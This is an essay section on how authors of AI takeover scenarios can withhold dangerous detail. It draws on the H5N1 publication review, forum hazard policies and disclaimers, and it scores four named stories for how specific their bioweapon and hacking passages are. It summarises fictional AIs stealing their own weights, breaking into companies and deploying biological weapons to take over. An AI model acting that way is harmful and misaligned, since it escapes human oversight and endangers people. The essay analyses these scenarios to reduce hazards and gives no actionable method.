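The review of two bird flu papers is a much better-documented example of experts searching a text for danger. In 2011, two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*.

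According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, for its opinion on the papers, and it voted unanimously against publishing either in full. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the "methodological and other details that could enable replication", according to the National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). On the specificity scale, this would cut a paper from level 4 to roughly level 2, so readers would learn what the virus can do but not how to make it. The board also wanted the papers to say more about the public health benefits of the research and the safety precautions in the laboratories.

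The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity could only request that journals omit details of the two H5N1 studies. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the board had no legal power to stop publication or require changes. Board members and others told reporters that they knew of no precedent for the request, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

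The plan soon proved difficult to carry out. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in September and then to journalists, according to a 2011 statement by Bruce Alberts, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, reprinted by Bionity. The government had promised to set up secure access to the missing details for researchers with a legitimate need, but nobody managed to do it. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Both groups then revised their papers.

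The board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members questioned the scientists and consulted flu researchers, public health officials, journal editors and security experts. The government had also arranged a classified briefing. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further clarification.

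The advisers disagreed mainly about whether Fouchier's paper would help someone make a dangerous virus soon. The majority thought it would not, because the mutations in the revised paper didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. They also expected the data to help people monitor the virus in nature and worried that withholding it would damage international cooperation. The minority thought the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that anyone could use its data for monitoring in the near future and feared that it might draw attention away from more important mutations in the wild. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

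People could support the reversal without thinking the details were safe. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes a board member, Ken Berns, who said redaction could not work because there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The remaining options were to publish the details for everyone or keep them from nearly everyone, including people working on defences.

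### What the board had

A scenario author has a much narrower range of knowledge than the board. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting members from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, along with non-voting members from 15 federal agencies. The board could also hear secret information about who might want to misuse the research, whereas a scenario author has to guess who might misuse a passage and can't check the guess with an intelligence agency.

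The board also had the cooperation of journals, which held back two major papers for months while it deliberated, though it could not order them to. Someone who publishes on a personal website has no editor to insist on a delay. There is no government body to turn to either, since even the 2024 American policy, as Epstein points out, covered only government-funded research.

Finally, the board had to vote and give reasons, which left a record of disagreement. Eighteen experts read the same paper with the same evidence available, and a third of them thought it too dangerous to publish. If Fouchier had consulted one of them at random, he would have had a one in three chance of hearing that objection. If he had consulted three, the chance would have been about 73%. An author who shows a draft to one knowledgeable friend and hears no complaint therefore has less evidence that it is safe to publish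 than they may think.

Authors can still easily copy some of the board's methods. It supports publication unless people could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk", or the danger is too great for any benefit to justify. Nearly every passage in these scenarios would probably pass that test, including Clymer's description of a laboratory, which gives no method for the hardest steps. But the board designed the test for research that might save lives. A detail in a story rarely has benefits on that scale, so an author can reasonably be stricter.

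The board also complained that scientists and funders should identify such problems early in a project, and certainly before a manuscript is ready for publication. This applies to stories too, because an author who asks for advice on an outline can still choose a different weapon before several scenes depend on it.

The publicity is one thing not to copy. The controversy attracted attention worldwide, and anyone who might be interested could learn from it that the two papers contained something a government wanted to hide. That is an attention hazard, and the board could hardly avoid creating one while advising in public on famous research. A private conversation about a draft doesn't alert people in this way.

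### Informal advice

Bakerlee and Alexanian, whose guidance supplied many of the questions for deciding what to withhold, advise people to consult others, ideally senior people in biosecurity, before doing anything significant on their own to reduce catastrophic biological risks. They give publishing a blog post as an example, so the advice seems to apply to publishing a takeover scenario that includes a pandemic.

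Their reason is that one person can permanently release a hazard that everyone else has kept secret. Suppose 25 people think of the same hazard, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 72%. If each must first persuade one adviser, who independently has the same 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that somebody publishes falls to about 6%.

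Advisers are often not fully independent, especially in a field where the same few people comment on each other's scenarios. Friends who share an author's assumptions may make the same mistakes, so an adviser from outside the field, such as a working microbiologist, would probably reduce the risk of publishing dangerous detail more than another AI forecaster would.

Bakerlee takes questions through a short form, which can be submitted anonymously, and Alexanian answers general questions by email. They mention that Alexanian is not a grantmaker in the field, presumably because people may hesitate to admit a mistake to someone who might fund them. They also ask people not to describe a possible hazard in the first message, since they can arrange a safer way to discuss it, such as a phone call. An author following this advice would say that a draft contains a passage about a pathogen, but would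 not attach the passage.

An author who doesn't want to contact anyone can still compare a draft with the guidance's list of topics that seem safe to discuss, which experienced colleagues have checked. The list includes Kawaoka's bird flu paper. In 2011 the board wanted the journals to remove the paper's methods, but by 2024 two cautious biosecurity specialists were offering it to beginners as a safe example. Mentioning a paper that has been famous for over a decade adds very little risk, though the board may still have been right to worry when the work was new.

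### What the forums prohibit

Many scenario authors post or cross-post their work on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which belongs to a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Moderators on both sites can remove dangerous material, but some users, especially on LessWrong, distrust the moderators. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who had known about it but had not helped create it. Yudkowsky, who ran the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of the argument. The ban made the argument famous, and many users concluded that moderators could use an idea's danger as an excuse to suppress debate.

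In 2012 Yudkowsky introduced a deletion policy in *Meta deletion policy*, calling it "my attempt to codify the informal rules I've been working by". One item covered information hazards, and another covered topics that moderators had asked people to stop discussing. One user observed that the information hazard item excluded mental health reasons, and so didn't seem to cover the Roko case, the best-remembered deletion. The second item did cover that case, as well as any other topic the moderators chose.

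Other objections were more practical. One person asked moderators to send people copies of their deleted posts. The owner of a mailing list reported that it had run for its first decade or so without controversy, although he did little more than block spam. Users also doubted a cautionary tale about a Pokémon episode. In the tale, the episode's flashing lights sent 685 children to hospital, most of whom had seen the flashes in news reports. One user found an account in which 618 children had gone to hospital before the news reports began. More children fell ill afterwards, so repeating the flashes did harm, but the reports seem to have caused a much smaller share of the harm than the tale suggested.

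LessWrong now has a different team and has rewritten its rules. Its current list of removable material includes, "to a very limited degree", anything that seriously threatens the site's long-term values, mission and culture. Around 2019, a user asked what that meant. A team member replied that they were not confident exactly where to draw the line, and that a proper explanation would probably need its own post. The team expected to use the clause extremely rarely, but preferred not to promise that it would never delete anything else. It also said that authors would always keep access to their deleted text, and that it could usually unlist a post instead, so that only people with a link would find it.

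*Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* is the most useful explanation of how the site's moderators think about dangerous information. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a user wanted LessWrong to delete a post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as an information hazard. In response, an administrator refuses and explains why.

The administrator thinks people who work on catastrophic biological risks agree that two kinds of information should be suppressed: designs, even rough ones, for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses that adversaries could exploit now. If somebody posted their best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill 1% of humanity or more, the administrator would move the post back to the author's drafts, talk to the author and introduce them to people who had thought about the problem. The administrator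 would reserve permanent removal for someone who didn't care about the danger.

The administrator argued that criticism of a government agency is different, even when it might lead to deaths. Readers needed to know how far they could trust official advice, and agencies are most likely to improve when people point out their failures during a crisis. The administrator would make an exception to open discussion for a threat to humanity's existence, but didn't consider a loss of trust in the CDC to be one. The user who had objected to the post replied that the real issue was its quality, because it contained factual errors and urged people with no knowledge of the disease to ignore the CDC.

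The two were partly arguing about different things, since a post can be too careless for a good website without being an information hazard. The administrator's distinction still seems right, but it is hard to apply to other cases. The administrator first suggested that advice on escaping a quarantine would be another clear case for removal, then withdrew the example in a note because people might give such advice to protest against a government they distrusted. That left pathogen designs as the only example without this difficulty.

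The EA Forum's rule is shorter. Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, whose list of moderators dates from August 2025, includes "Information hazards that concern us" among the things that moderators may delete or edit out. The guide doesn't define the phrase, so its scope depends largely on who "us" refers to. Moderators tell authors when they remove something and will discuss whether a revised version might be acceptable. Authors can also appeal through a form.

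### How the rules would apply to a takeover story

The LessWrong administrator was writing about biology, not takeover scenarios, but the two kinds of suppressible information can also be applied to passages from the scenarios. The last column is a guess at what a moderator with the same view would do.

| Passage | Is it a pathogen design? | Does it reveal a current weakness? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
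| joec's opening message | No | No | Leave it alone |
| The extinction passage in *AI 2027* | No, it gives only effects | No | Leave it alone |
| Clymer's laboratory | Partly, since it names an organism and some milestones but gives no method | No | Perhaps talk to the author |
| The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* | No | Arguably, since it names a type of weakness and a real product | Perhaps talk to the author |

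Under this approach, a moderator would not remove a story for being frightening or for making people distrust AI companies, which should reassure authors who remember the Roko case. Black-box descriptions would also be allowed. The EA Forum's option of editing out a passage suits fiction particularly well, because the dangerous detail is likely to be one or two sentences in a very long text.

It is hard to find out whether moderators have ever done this to a takeover story. *LW Moderation*, LessWrong's index of posts about moderation, prominently lists disputes about bans, abuse of the voting system and quarrels between users, and none of those titles mentions a takeover story. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because if a moderator sent a story back to its author's drafts and the author quietly changed a paragraph, other users might never hear about it. This private approach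 would also leave less evidence the better it worked.

Forums have much less influence over works on their authors' own sites. LessWrong could remove its copy of Veld's scenario, for example, but the original would stay online. The administrator admits that pathogen designs removed from the forum could also remain available elsewhere, but argues that removal is still worthwhile because LessWrong ranks highly in search engines. That is a good reason to remove an obscure post. But *AI 2027* reached millions of readers through its own site, so removing a forum copy would achieve almost nothing and might well draw attention to the passage in question.

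Moderators can still raise concerns with an author privately, and some were well placed to do so. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, built the *AI 2027* website. Its head, Oliver Habryka, who has written several of LessWrong's posts on moderation, worked on that site and also made the one for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their job was to design the websites, and neither project credits him or his colleagues with checking the text for hazards. But people who regularly decide what is too dangerous for LessWrong had a chance to see at least one of these works before publication.

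A forum has its greatest influence over the comments. When an author withholds a mechanism, sceptical readers ask how the attack could work, and a well-meaning reader may try to answer. Leaving it out then achieves little, because the missing detail appears directly below the story. Moderators can remove such a comment within minutes if someone reports it, so an author who has left out something dangerous could warn the moderators before posting and ask them to watch the discussion.

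## Telling readers that something was left out

An author who cuts a dangerous detail must decide whether to tell readers. The cut is a flagged omission if the author says that something was deliberately left out, and a silent omission if the author doesn't mention the gap, which leaves readers to guess whether it was deliberate. The most direct flag is a non-actionability disclaimer, a statement that the author has left out, or has checked for, details that could help someone cause harm.

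### What the disclaimers cover

Authors of takeover scenarios disclaim a great deal, mostly to prevent a particular misreading of the story.

| What the author disclaims | Who disclaims it | What they tell the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Clymer | He expects slower and more controllable progress than in his story |
| The date | AI Futures Project, Veld | 2027 was the team's most likely single year, not its median forecast |
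| Recommendation | AI Futures Project | The scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" |
| The route | Yudkowsky and Soares | Sable takes one path among many that end the same way |
| Expertise | Clymer | His guesses are "probably wildly off" |

Disclaimers about harmful detail are much harder to find. Clymer's story has none, despite its detailed weapon passage. Veld doesn't include one either, even in his footnotes. The main text of *AI 2027* has more than a dozen boxes explaining the thinking behind the story, but none mentions withholding anything dangerous. The nearest thing to a disclaimer is the footnote on military technology, which calls its list of ideas "still very incomplete" without giving a reason.

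Yudkowsky and Soares say on their book's website that they chose their setup because it was plausible and easy to write. Another page on the site, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, explains the pace of the story. Neither page gives the risk of misuse as a reason for leaving anything out.

Even a clear disclaimer can fail if it is in the wrong place. The AI Futures Project explained in the first footnote of *AI 2027* that it expected somewhat slower progress than the scenario shows, but many people still took 2027 as its forecast. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Vitalik Buterin's critique with comments. In it, Kokotajlo pointed to the footnote and regretted not repeating the point more often. A reader replied that he had named it "AI 2027", and Kokotajlo answered that one colleague had wanted "AI 2028" and another "AI Endgame".

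In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note about the date to the introduction, "to prevent misunderstandings". Two months later, Veld put a similar note near the top of his scenario. If readers can miss a footnote that qualifies the title, they would probably also miss one about biology at the end of a long story.

### Essays that mention the problem

The clearest statement that detail was left out is in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on his personal blog on 26 January 2026. In a section about people using AI to cause destruction, Amodei writes that he won't go into detail about making biological weapons, "for reasons that should be obvious".

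Amodei's reasons for leaving out detail follow from his view that the ability to release a plague and the desire to do so rarely occur in the same person. Someone with the skill usually has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while an angry loner usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability. Written instructions could give the loner some of that ability too, so it would be odd for Amodei to supply them.

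After telling readers that he is leaving something out, Amodei still names the class of organism that appears in Clymer's story and in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and explains why scientists fear it. That is level 3 of the specificity scale. He also reports how poorly DNA suppliers screened orders in one test, but doesn't name the suppliers. He leaves out the method of production, which he says includes specific steps that are not widely known.

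Amodei's background makes it easier to believe that he left out detail on purpose. He has a doctorate in biophysics, and his company tests whether its models can help people make such weapons, so he is unlikely to have omitted the detail out of ignorance. Readers would have learned much less from the same statement by Clymer, who is not a biologist.

A scenario could easily include a sentence like this. Clymer interrupts his story to complain about writing it, and the AI Futures Project interrupts *AI 2027* with boxes. Either could have added a line about withheld detail without disrupting the story any further.

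The physicist Michael Nielsen has written about a related difficulty, also in essays and talks rather than scenarios. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he discusses "persuasion paradoxes" that make it inherently hard to present strong evidence for or against the risk. He also asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple ways to cause a catastrophe. A sceptic who doubts that such a recipe exists could reasonably ask to see one, but anyone who had one should refuse to show it. The honest response is then to say that something has been left out, but this gives the sceptic no new evidence.

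An author can avoid the problem by using an argument that doesn't need the missing detail. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI ever escapes control. He thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. An author who makes this argument doesn't have to describe how an AI would win a war.

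Authors can also take concrete detail from history. Nielsen (2026) opens *Which Future?* with Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The disaster shows that experts can badly misjudge a new technology. Nielsen doesn't need to withhold anything to make that point, because he is describing a famous accident and not proposing a new weapon.

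### Four reasons for the same gap

A detail may be missing because it is dangerous, because the author doesn't know it, because readers wouldn't believe it, or because it would slow the story.

The AI Futures Project admits ignorance when it compares its task to predicting a stronger chess player's moves. That ignorance covers everything the AI does late in the story, including the biological attack. But the project guessed anyway, in some places in detail, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why some passages are so much shorter than others.

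Scenario writers are most open about leaving something out when readers might not believe it. In a box on "superpersuasion", the AI Futures Project writes that it is deliberately not claiming that a superintelligent AI could talk any human into anything, because such claims "naturally engender skepticism" and the group isn't sure they are true. The AI in its story, Agent-5, therefore relies on ordinary office politics and lobbying. The group adds that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, and that the story probably underestimates what Agent-5 could do.

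This is an excellent example of a flagged omission, though it has nothing to do with harm. Readers learn what is missing, why, and in which direction the story is likely to be wrong. The scenario interrupts its plot to explain this gap. It evidently could have done the same for the weapons that kill almost everyone, but does not.

Authors may also add material to make a story believable. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Sable's makers could simply have told it to improve itself as much as possible, and that it might plausibly have become superintelligent right away. The story could then have skipped from the opening of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9. The book takes the slower route partly because a sudden leap would have felt less plausible to readers. So authors may describe a step at length even if they don't consider it essential.

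Kokotajlo explained the brief weapon passage in *AI 2027* in an online comment three months after publication. He wrote that he felt the real events would be much less "clean" than the scenario, and that the authors "were under pressure to keep things simple and wordcount low". This suggests that the passage was short to keep the story moving. Caution could have been a second reason that he didn't mention, because he was asked about plausibility and not about misuse. Most readers of the scenario will never see the comment.

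Veld leaves out more, and he explains why in a footnote. In his story, the treaty between the AIs holds, so the biological weapons stay in storage. He says the treaty could equally have collapsed into a world war, and that he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was "more tractable to model". His stated reason is convenience, though a reader might suspect caution, because he would have had to describe the weapons in use if he had written the war.

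Suppose that stories leave out detail in 100 places, and that in 10 of them the author has withheld something dangerous. If no author flags these gaps as deliberate omissions of dangerous detail, a reader can only put the chance that a given gap hides something dangerous at 10%. Now suppose that authors flag eight of the 10 dangerous gaps, and that other authors, who want to sound knowledgeable, falsely flag four of the remaining 90. Eight of the 12 flagged gaps are then dangerous, so the chance for a flagged gap rises to about 67%.

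| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The author withheld a dangerous detail | 8 | 2 |
| The gap has another reason | 4 | 86 |
| Chance that the gap hides a dangerous detail | 67% | about 2% |

A flagged gap probably means that something real was withheld, even if a few authors bluff about having more detail. If flagging were common, an unflagged gap would almost certainly mean that nothing was withheld. But flagging is currently so rare in takeover scenarios that readers can infer almost nothing from a missing flag.

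### How readers interpreted the gaps

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, read the weapon passage in *AI 2027* as a technical claim. He quoted it in full and tried to show that the weapon would fail. By his estimate, better air could cut the transmission of a disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Those factors multiply to 18, and he gave a range of about 10 to 20, which he said would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

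The arithmetic works at the upper end of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, so an outbreak would stop growing. A 10-fold reduction would still leave 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease would keep spreading, but far more slowly.

A more basic difficulty is that the AI Futures Project never says the diseases spread through the air. Buterin concedes that his biological argument doesn't cover one class of organism, the same class that *AI 2027* names in its other ending. If the AI Futures Project had that class in mind for the attack, much of his calculation wouldn't apply. Because the scenario omits this detail, Buterin had to guess which attack to argue against, and the AI Futures Project can reply that he guessed wrong.

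They didn't use that excuse. Kokotajlo accepted that the attack might turn into a messy war, but argued that humanity would still lose, because the AIs people relied on to build their defences would be on the other side. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of three to five pages, and predicted that Buterin would run into problems working out who would build the defences and when. This moves the demand for detail from the author to the critic, which is fair for defences, because detailed plans for cleaner air don't help an attacker much.

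Other commenters under Kokotajlo's repost offered their own explanations for the thin passage. One argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any human could suggest. Another thought the authors had picked biological weapons because they are easy to imagine, and that it was unfair to ask them to think like a superintelligence. A third filled the gap by listing more kinds of attack that an AI might combine. None of them considered whether the authors had left something out for safety.

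Clymer's readers didn't raise the possibility either. One gave three reasons why the plot could not happen, starting with the claim that people could not make a biological weapon without realising it. Another congratulated him and said he was closer to realistic biological threats than he thought. This reader may have had no special knowledge. But if an expert publicly confirms part of a story, readers can no longer dismiss that part as invention, and even a careful author cannot control this.

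In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain about another kind of vagueness in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin the essay by saying that their opponents think this work will destroy the world.

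Barnett and colleagues want evidence that AI systems trained with current methods develop alien goals, and predictions that someone could test on today's models. They compare the book's suspicion of friendly AI to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. Their objection isn't about how Sable's virus works, so keeping the virus vague didn't make the book less convincing to them.

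A disclaimer that actionable details were left out might have made things worse, because readers who already think a theory is untestable would hear "we know more but can't tell you" as another claim they can't test. An author who expects such readers should make sure the main argument doesn't depend on the withheld details.

When an author explains a gap, readers discuss the decision on its merits, as they do with the AI Futures Project's explanation of why it invented OpenBrain. One of Veld's readers agreed that it had made sense at first to avoid choosing which real company would lead, but made the useful suggestion that the next scenario should name the companies, because each would behave differently. Readers of the weapon passage had no stated choice to discuss, so they argued about whether the attack would work.

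### Do people notice missing information?

Sceptics such as Buterin and Kaveh examined the gaps closely, but most readers probably don't. Psychologists have found in several settings that people tend to overlook missing information, a tendency called "omission neglect".

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Other participants saw a version without several major causes, such as ignition faults. They should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems" to account for the missing causes, but they assigned only about 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

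A more recent experiment used a written story, which is closer to what scenario readers see. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher had 1,261 Americans read about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. One group read arguments for both options, a second read only those for merging, and a third read only those for staying separate. People with half the information felt about as well informed as people with all of it. Nearly nine in ten people in the second group recommended a merger, compared with about a quarter of the third group and a little over half of the group that read both sides.

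Telling people that something is missing helps less than one might hope. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996), asked students to predict how juries would decide legal disputes. Some students read only one side's arguments and knew it. Their predictions still leaned towards that side, and they were more confident than students who had read both sides. When the researchers asked them to consider how strong the other side's case might be, the bias shrank but didn't disappear.

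People are also too trusting when someone has a motive for silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number, and the first player earned more if the guess was higher. Silence should therefore have suggested a low number. Many guessers still guessed too high, although they improved when they repeatedly learned the right answer. Readers of takeover scenarios seldom get such feedback, because authors rarely explain afterwards what they left out.

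None of these experiments used takeover scenarios, and no other experiment seems to have done so. The closest comparison is imperfect, because someone given half the arguments about a school lacks facts that would change the decision, while a reader who isn't told the name of a fictional virus may lack nothing important. Researchers could easily run a proper test by giving people the same weapon passage with no note, a general note at the start, or a flag at the gap, then asking how plausible they found the passage and how much they wanted to look up the missing part.

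If omission neglect does apply, most readers would not notice a gap that the author didn't mention. The story would then lose little of its force, and anyone looking for dangerous ideas might miss the gap too. But those readers would also think they had seen a more complete argument than they had, and an author who wants to persuade people honestly should be reluctant to benefit from that.

### Ways to mark a gap

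Scientists have had to tell readers about omissions more often than storytellers have. The 2013 papers on botulinum toxin, for example, said that the researchers had left out the genetic sequence and would release it once there was an effective treatment.

Tiered access goes further by letting some readers see the missing material. Wittmann and colleagues used it for *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). The paper reports that AI tools could help people get dangerous proteins past the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. The team worked with the software's developers to improve it before publishing. The paper gives the general findings, and an independent organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. Researchers who request these must say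 who they are and why they want access, and the most hazardous material has the strictest conditions.

A scenario's author could offer specialists a fuller version in the same way, and a sceptical biologist could then report whether the missing passage was convincing. But an organisation would have to agree to store the text and judge requests, which is a lot of work for a few paragraphs of fiction, and someone could steal the text. For most stories, it is better not to write the dangerous version at all.

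A cryptographic fingerprint lets someone prove that they have a text without showing it. The fingerprint is a short code that a hash function calculates from a text of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the text. An author can therefore publish the code today and the text years later, and anyone can then run the calculation to confirm that the author hasn't changed a word.

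The simplest version would be dangerous for a short secret. Suppose an author withholds only the name of a disease, and there are 500 plausible candidates. A curious reader could calculate all 500 codes in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the author adds a long random number, *r*, to the message, *m*, and publishes the code for both together:

*h* = H(*r*, *m*)

If *r* has 128 bits, a reader would have to search 500 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 1.7 × 10⁴¹, which is far more than any computer could search. The author keeps *r* secret until releasing it with the message.

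Anthropic used fingerprints in April 2026, when it described the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found many flaws in widely used software, and most had no fix yet. The company published fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports and promised to publish the reports themselves after the software's maintainers had had time to respond. Readers who doubted the claims could then check them.

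Publishing a fingerprint of the hidden text suits software better than biology, because a dangerous biological detail might never become safe to reveal, and readers could then never check it against the fingerprint. A fingerprint also doesn't show that the hidden text is true or dangerous, since the fingerprint of a shopping list looks just like that of a weapon design. A scenario author could show the text privately to a specialist, who could check the content and confirm that it matches the fingerprint, but readers would then be trusting the specialist and would hardly need the fingerprint.

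### The cost of a mark

Telling readers that something was left out draws their attention to it. In about 1637, the mathematician Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof of a theorem, but that the margin was too narrow to contain it. His note prompted a search that lasted more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles found a proof in the 1990s using methods that Fermat could not have known. Most mathematicians now think Fermat was mistaken in believing he had a proof.

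The same could happen with a weapon. In the invented example above, a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a gap hides something dangerous, and flags raise that estimate to 67%. They do the same for a reader who wants to cause harm. A public flag reaches both readers, so informing only the sceptic requires restricted access.

Telling readers that something was left out of a black-box description requires particular care, because it can make the passage more hazardous without adding any biology. If an author describes a disease only by its effects, readers may assume that it is imaginary. If the author adds, "I know which organism could do this, but I won't name it," readers learn that somebody believes a real organism fits the description, and they can use the properties described to search for it.

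Amodei's flag avoids this problem because readers already know that instructions for making biological weapons are dangerous, and his refusal to give them doesn't reveal which weapon or step he has in mind. A flag like this carries very little risk. The risk rises as the flag gets more specific, and it is highest when readers wouldn't otherwise have guessed that the subject was dangerous.

For most takeover scenarios, the best compromise is probably a general note near the start. It might read: "This story does not explain how its weapons or cyberattacks work. Some of those details are invented, some are unknown to the author, and anything that seemed dangerous has been left out." Readers would know not to treat a thin passage as the author's whole case, but they couldn't tell which gaps were left because the details seemed dangerous. The note wouldn't help a sceptic assess any particular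 passage, because a note specific enough to do that could also help an attacker.

Such a note has to be true. An author who hasn't looked for dangerous details shouldn't suggest otherwise, because reviewers and moderators might then check the text less carefully. If a specialist has read the draft, the author can say so about the whole work without identifying the chapter that caused concern. The note also belongs in the main text, given what happened to the AI Futures Project's footnote about the date.

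Authors could add a general note to scenarios that are already online, as the AI Futures Project did for its forecast. They should be more careful about marking the place where they have just removed something, because old copies of popular websites are easy to find and the mark would show readers exactly which paragraph to compare.

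## Comparing scenarios for consistency

Four takeover scenarios are similar enough to compare directly: Clymer's story, *AI 2027*, the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Veld's variation on *AI 2027*. All four appeared between February 2025 and January 2026, and each has an AI developer, a biological weapon and at least one cyberattack. joec's story begins after the takeover, so it has no comparable scene.

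### How to score a passage

To score a passage, a reader first decides where it ends and whether to include any attached box or footnote. The reader then ignores the plot and considers only the details about the weapon or the attack. The score is the highest level that any of these details reaches on the specificity scale, which runs from 0 (outcome only) to 4 (quantities or ordered steps).

Numbers can describe either a method or its results, so they need some care. The amount of an ingredient a weapon requires would be level 4, but the number of people the weapon killed is level 2 at most.

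Two passages in *AI 2027* score two levels apart. The extinction passage scores 2. It includes a count of weapons and a sequence of events, but both could stay the same if the AI had used a completely different organism, so they reveal almost nothing about the method. The expandable box about the theft of Agent-2 scores 4 because its numbers and sequence describe what the thieves do.

The size of the gap depends on how much of the scenario the reader counts:

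| What the reader counts | Biological weapon | Theft | More detailed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending, box closed | 2 | 1 | Weapon, by one level |
| Race ending, box open | 2 | 4 | Theft, by two levels |
| Both endings, box open | 3 | 4 | Theft, by one level |

Readers who never open the box learn less about the theft than about the weapons. If they also read the slowdown ending, they find a named class of organism, which halves the gap.

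The comparison below includes boxes and footnotes. The weapons score is for the main biological weapon that a hostile AI uses or stockpiles, and the hacking score is the highest for any attack. These rules are stricter about hacking than about weapons, so they show *AI 2027* at its least consistent. The levels are ranks, so a gap of two isn't twice as bad as a gap of one, and an average score would be meaningless.

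### The four scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Biological weapon | Highest cyberattack | AI companies | What the disclaimers cover | Recorded hazard review | First published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer, February 2025 | 4 | 3 | Invented | Prediction, expertise | None | His own blog |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 2 | 4 | Invented | Date, recommendation | None | Its own website |
| The Sable story, September 2025 | 2 | 1 | Invented | Route, timing | None | Printed book |
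| Veld, January 2026 | 2 | 2 to 3 | Invented | Date | None | The AI Futures Project's blog |

"None" in the review column means only that the credits don't mention a search for dangerous content.

The Sable story has a low hacking score because Yudkowsky and Soares made the unusual choice to leave Sable's methods open. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable steals its own eight-terabyte file of weights by one of several possible methods, and the story doesn't settle on one. It also leaves open how Sable gets the use of 2,000 AI chips. The book's line about a later break-in, which AI in Context quotes, gives no method either, and copies of Sable simply "break into Galvanic". The full text may be more specific elsewhere. Besides being cautious, leaving the method open means a critic can't refute the plot by finding a flaw in one method.

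Sable's virus is the hardest entry to score because the study guide includes one vague phrase about how it acts on the body. A careful reader could count the phrase as a mechanism and score the passage at level 3. Another could score it at level 2, because the phrase fits so many possible viruses that it adds nothing to the list of effects. The scale doesn't specify how general a mechanism can be and still count as one.

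This matters because the table is so small. If the virus is scored at level 2, three of the four scenarios have the same weapon score, and most authors appear to stop at that level. If it is scored at level 3, only two match. The gap between weapons and hacking in the Sable story also grows from one level to two, as large as the gap in *AI 2027*. A more reliable comparison would need at least two people to score every passage separately and publish their disagreements.

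### Is each scenario consistent within itself?

None of the four scenarios clearly gives weapons and hacking the same level of detail. Clymer's scenario and the Sable story are each one level more detailed about weapons, while *AI 2027* is two levels more detailed about hacking. Veld's scenario either has no gap or is slightly more detailed about hacking, depending on how one scores a brief mention of hidden access to military software.

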